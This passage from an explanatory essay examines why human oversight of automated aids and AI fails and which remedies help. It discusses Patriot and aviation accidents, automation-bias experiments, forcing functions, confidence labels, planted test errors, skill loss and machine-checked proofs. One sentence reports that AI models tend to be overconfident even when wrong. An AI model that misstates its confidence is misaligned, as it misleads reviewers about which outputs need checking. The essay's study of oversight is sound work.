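The second Patriot accident fits Elish's argument well. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he did not stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unjustified, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. By contrast, the official investigations of the *Royal Majesty*, Air France 447 and the Tornado examined equipment, training and organisations as well as the operators. Careful investigators can therefore resist the tendency to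 blame the nearest person. Elish's argument also does not excuse every operator. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had poor equipment and training, but he also misled his captain about the buoy.

Misplaced blame can make future accidents more likely. If a reviewer takes the blame for an AI's errors, the company that chose the AI and set the reviewer's workload has less reason to improve either.

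### The case for keeping oversight

Accident reports make human oversight look unreliable partly because investigators study the occasions when it failed. When a ship's officer notices a GPS fault and corrects the course, there is no official inquiry. Even on the *Royal Majesty*, the lookouts saw the warning signs and reported them, and the human check failed because no one acted on their reports.

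A poor check can also be much better than none. If an aid misses 1% of events, someone who does as badly as Skitka's students still reduces uncaught failures from 100 per 10,000 events to 41. The assumption of independence overstated the benefit of the check by predicting that only 3 would remain.

People may also have information that the machine lacks. With a better view of the airspace, the Patriot crew might have known that the Tornado was friendly, even though nothing in their computer showed it. A person can notice that someone is using a system for a purpose its designers never intended, and can hear an appeal from an applicant whose circumstances do not fit the form. For these reasons, someone should have the authority to intervene even where the AI is more accurate on average, though that person will sometimes overturn a correct decision.

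Kahn and colleagues conclude that human involvement cannot prevent every accident, but well-adjusted human and technical safeguards together offer the best chance of reducing risk. This is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. The hospital could keep its radiologists as a check on the program, but it would have to measure how many cancers they detect after the program has missed them, instead of assuming they detect 97%.

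## What reduces over-reliance and skill loss

If a hospital's radiologists overlook too many of the cancers its program misses, the hospital can try to change how carefully they check, what the program shows them, how well they read scans, or how much they have to check. Some of the easiest remedies failed when researchers tested them, and most of the others take time, annoy people or lead them to reject more good advice.

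### Warnings, reminders and a second person

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) had 186 medical students diagnose three written cases that each fitted two diagnoses. The students then read an argument for the diagnosis they had rejected, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. They changed it 15.9% of the time when a notice warned them that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and 15.3% of the time without the notice.

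These students gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about people who trust a chatbot. It also can't show whether a warning helps people catch errors, because both diagnoses were plausible.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) tested instructions, reminders and crew size in one experiment. In it, 144 students flew Skitka's simulator alone or in pairs, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Skitka's report to NASA gives the results for three kinds of training.

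| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check the directives | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Telling students that they must check made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each directive. Training that explained commission and omission errors reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a directive prompts people to remember their training, and they get no such prompt when the aid fails to announce an event.

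The benefit may not extend to professionals. In 2001 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported a similar experiment with airline crews in a cockpit simulator, where neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. Instructions are also unreliable with AI reviewers. The wording that worked best in Liu and Gao's first tests failed on new code.

A second crew member did not help either. Skitka's students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. If two people missed events independently at that rate, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs did no better than students working alone. Paying a second person to watch the same screen may therefore add almost no protection.

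### Accountability for accuracy

In their 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with 181 students on the simpler simulator. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who were accountable for other parts of the task, such as tracking the target, did not.

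Accountability may have made the students weigh the evidence more carefully, as Skitka and her co-workers intended, or the students may just have tried harder at whatever someone was going to judge. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by paying another group for accuracy without asking them to justify anything. In later experiments with AI, payment helped Marcoccia's participants only slightly and a bonus made no clear difference to Beck's, which suggests that money alone does little.

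Motivation could explain why the pilots did not respond to accountability. A professional pilot already has strong reasons to avoid shutting down the wrong engine, so a researcher's request to justify the decision adds little motivation. Students using a simulator for course credit have much more room to try harder. If so, accountability will most help people who currently have little reason to care about errors, such as a reviewer whose employer measures only how many cases she closes.

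The employer also has to choose which mistakes to hold a reviewer accountable for. If she answers only for the errors she lets through, she can protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful, including a lot of good advice. Holding her accountable for wrong rejections too removes that incentive, but someone then has to find out which rejections were wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Withholding the advice until people have given their own answer is a more direct way to make them look at the evidence. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

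In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI, using a task in which people chose ingredients to replace in meals. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants tended to prefer the designs they performed worse with.

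Such designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. These people are presumably also more likely to accept advice unchecked, so the interventions may be least effective for the people most prone to over-reliance.

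Deciding first also removes most of the time saving an aid provides. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan alone and four with the program's marks, she will need at least ten if she has to read it alone first. This may be worthwhile if the hospital bought the program to find more cancers, but not if it bought it to get through more scans. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective steps against over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome.

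A designer could have the software interrupt only users who seem to be relying on it too much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and started without understanding the task. Software could detect the copying and ask the user to check the text, though copying a correct paragraph is often sensible.

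### Keeping the two judgments apart

An organisation can also keep the AI's answer from the person altogether. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and if not, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. Separate judgments produced the right answer 4.45 percentage points more often. The table shows what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed.

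| Case | Right answers when the first person sees the AI's advice | Right answers when a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from the AI's errors but also meant they rejected much of its good advice. The second person was much more likely to side with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Separate judgment therefore gained about eight right answers per 100 cases in the first row and lost about four per 100 in the second.

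Separate judgment improved accuracy, but people caught fewer of the AI's errors. If accepting an AI error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct AI answer, the losses in the second row outweigh the gains in the first. This might be the case for a hospital that uses an AI to rule out cancer.

Separate judgment also needs more people. The second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and the first person judged every case without help. That practice could be good for the first person's skill, but Berger and colleagues did not measure this. They also calculated their results from judgments that people had already made alone. In a real workplace, people might take less care if they knew that an AI and perhaps a colleague would judge the same case.

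### Showing when the aid may be wrong

A person with limited time needs to know which outputs to check. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied this with 30 flight instructors, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its confidence level at each moment. Those who saw the current confidence level stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

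The 2026 trial in which doctors saw traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's recommendations had a similar result, although it combined the ratings with a figure for the model's overall accuracy. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. This wording helps only if the model expresses more uncertainty about its wrong answers than about its right ones, because otherwise people will reject good and bad answers alike.

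Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and labels 200 of the 1,000 as uncertain. A reviewer checks only those 200 and catches 80% of the errors among them.

| Wrong outputs among the 200 labelled uncertain | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 40 of the 50 | 32 |
| 10 of the 50, as if the AI had labelled outputs at random | 8 |

Checking all 1,000 outputs would catch 40 errors. With good confidence labels, the reviewer gets most of that benefit for a fifth of the work, but useless labels lead her to believe wrongly that she has checked what mattered. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. Before using such labels, an organisation should test whether errors are concentrated in the low-confidence outputs.

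Giving people other kinds of information may just make them more compliant. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. People rejected about 44% of the wrong advice with the plainest display, but only 36% with the richest. They also accepted more of the correct advice, so the share of cases in which they correctly accepted or rejected the advice rose from 62% to 67%. Accepting all of it would have brought that share to 75%. Whether the richer display counts as an improvement depends on whether one measures overall accuracy or the share of wrong advice caught.

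Another option is to give people information without recommending an action. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, this made wrong output less harmful. But people then have to make the decision themselves, which takes time, and they lose the benefit of a good recommendation.

Withholding part of an answer can also make it harder to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. A complete solution lets the reader test each step. *AI Watchdog* also cites a tool that divided a data analysis into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them verify and correct the analysis. *Is That Clear?* reports that questions that prompt people to reason about a model's answer can help them recognise flawed claims.

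### Experience of failure

Seeing an automated aid fail can make people more careful. Students in Manzey's study were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. Bahner and colleagues found that people who experienced failures in training checked the aid more afterwards. Employers can cheaply include some wrong outputs in the training cases. But the students in Manzey's study trusted the aid less for some time after a failure, and no one has shown that the extra care lasts for months.

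Returning the task to the person for a while can also restore attention. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this in 1996 in a flight simulation where participants supervised an automated engine monitor while doing other work. At first, the participants missed most of its failures. Some then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than those who had used the automation throughout.

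A cockpit simulation by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, cited by Bainbridge, suggests returning tasks to operators when they have time to spare. People did better with an autopilot, although manual control was better for a simpler task. Bainbridge also warns that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and have to know which tasks the computer is handling. Frequent handovers could create a new danger, that neither the operator nor the computer does a task because it has been left to the other.

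#### Planted errors

Seeing automation fail during training does not help someone who then goes years without seeing it fail again. An employer can keep errors from becoming too rare by planting fake ones in everyday work. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she spotted the weapon.

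Bainbridge opposed making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The objection is strong if the operator can't tell planted failures from real ones. If an AI errs once in 1,000 outputs and a manager secretly adds one error in every 100, the reviewer will think the AI errs about eleven times as often as it does. She may then spend too long on each output or stop using the AI.

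The airport method may avoid some of this, because the screener knows that some threat images are planted and learns immediately which ones they were. She can therefore expect to see threats often without concluding that passengers carry more weapons. A person reviewing AI output could likewise learn that most of the errors she sees are tests. She would probably still reject more correct outputs than before, because people who expect errors are more likely to see them.

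Planting errors also lets an employer estimate what share of them a reviewer catches, which may be the more valuable use. If a reviewer reads 200 outputs a day and the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, she will see about 20 real errors in 100 working days, and no one will know how many she missed. If one output in every 100 contains a planted error, she will see 200 planted errors in that time. If she catches 160 of them, her employer can estimate her catch rate for planted errors at 80%, give or take about six percentage points.

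That estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. An obvious error, such as a patient's age of 300, would test very little. The software also has to remove any planted error the reviewer misses, because it could harm a patient.

### Keeping skills in use

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a hospital where cancer specialists began using an AI called RadPlan to plan radiotherapy. About six months in, they reported getting worse at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans. One physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes feeling self-doubt even when disagreeing with it.

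The staff devised their own remedies. A doctor made at least one plan a week without the AI, to stay in practice. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. Predicting the output takes much less time than making a plan, and it makes people commit to a judgment before they see the output. The study did not test whether these habits preserved anyone's skill.

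Bainbridge had proposed something similar for plant operators, who could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Operators might welcome this, as she knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators switching it to manual. Where working by hand is impractical, she recommended simulators. A very simple one can teach how the process behaves in general, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one, which costs more.

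Practising without AI on real patients can harm them. If AI raises the share of colonoscopies in which doctors find an adenoma by 8 percentage points, and doctors work without it in one case in ten, they will miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. For some skills, a hospital can avoid this by using old cases. Radiologists could read a few scans each week from patients whose later history is known, and also learn what they had missed. This works less well for colonoscopy because the doctor has to steer the camera as well as recognise what it shows.

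Assistants can be designed to leave more of the work to people who are still learning. In Bastani's trial, students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints avoided the loss suffered by those who used the ordinary version. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that told people how they had recently been using an assistant and what this meant for their own practice. After getting this feedback, people asked the assistant for complete answers less often. But the paper describes it as a further challenge to make their later unaided work better than that of people who never had AI.

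Limiting how often people ask an AI for help may not be the best way to prevent skill loss. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's improvement was more closely associated with how much they reasoned for themselves than with how often they asked the AI for help. A student who asks ten small questions while solving a problem may learn more than one who asks a single question and gets the solution. However, the experiment was short and used a simulated assistant, and the association may exist because people who reason more learn more anyway.

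Hint-giving assistants also help only if people choose to use them. A student who just wants her homework done can open an ordinary chatbot instead. Schools can control which assistant students use in class, and employers can do the same at work, but an employer that limits staff to a hint-giving assistant loses much of the speed it bought the AI for.

None of these remedies has been shown to preserve an expert's skill over months of working with AI. Hümmer and colleagues, for example, recommend alternating between work with and without AI but did not test this. Testing it is difficult partly because researchers do not know how much skill experts lose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence as one contested observational study, lessons from aviation, and small or correlational findings. If experts in a trial kept their skill, researchers would find it hard to credit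 the practice schedule unless a comparison group had lost skill. The accountants studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regained skills through retraining, so some losses are reversible, but this does not show that regular practice would have prevented them.

### Outputs that a machine can check

The remedies so far try to make people better at checking, but for some tasks a computer can do the checking instead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when someone can verify a result automatically, as with a mathematical proof, they do not have to trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research, by contrast, needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight.

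In formal verification of software, a person states a property that a program must have, such as never reading memory that belongs to another program. An AI then writes a proof that the code has this property, and a separate program, the proof checker, tests every step. If any step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof, however persuasive the AI's explanation is. The checker is not subject to fatigue, and a long run of correct proofs does not make it less strict.

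Such proofs used to take too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

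Theorem Labs, Anthropic's partner in that project, explains in *lf-lean* how this could change the amount of human work. When people review code, their work grows with the amount of code, and faster review only reduces the work per item. For some tasks, such as translating programs from one language to another, people can instead define once the conditions every correct translation must meet. A computer then checks each translation against that definition, however many there are.

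People still have to judge whether they have proved the right property. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of names but specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the names in the input. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, which describes the verification of parts of a blockchain, sets the standard that a correctness property should rule out anything people would consider a bug. This standard is hard to meet because someone has to think of what could go wrong before stating a property that excludes it.

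A proof also depends on its assumptions. One of Anthropic's proofs shows that test programs built from a library for a type of chip cannot crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on inputs up to a set size, and it does not show that the programs compute the right answers. A manager who hears only that the library is "verified" may over-rely on the proof by trusting the library for things no one has proved.

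Reviewing a specification instead of each translation concentrates the human work in fewer decisions, each with larger consequences. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 translations, of which 10 are faulty. Reviewers who catch 80% of the faults leave 2. If they instead review a specification that each translation must be proved to meet, and there is a 2% chance that it has a gap that lets all 10 through, only 0.2 faults remain on average. But if the gap exists, all 10 get through, each with a valid proof. It makes sense to use some of the time saved to have several people examine the specification separately and to try to write bad programs that satisfy it.

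Most of the work that people now check has no complete specification that a computer could check it against. For example, nobody can write a rule that separates all correct diagnoses from wrong ones, or all fair decisions on benefit claims from unfair ones. A computer can still check parts of that work, such as whether a drug dose exceeds the maximum for the patient's weight, which leaves the doctor more time to consider whether it is the right drug.
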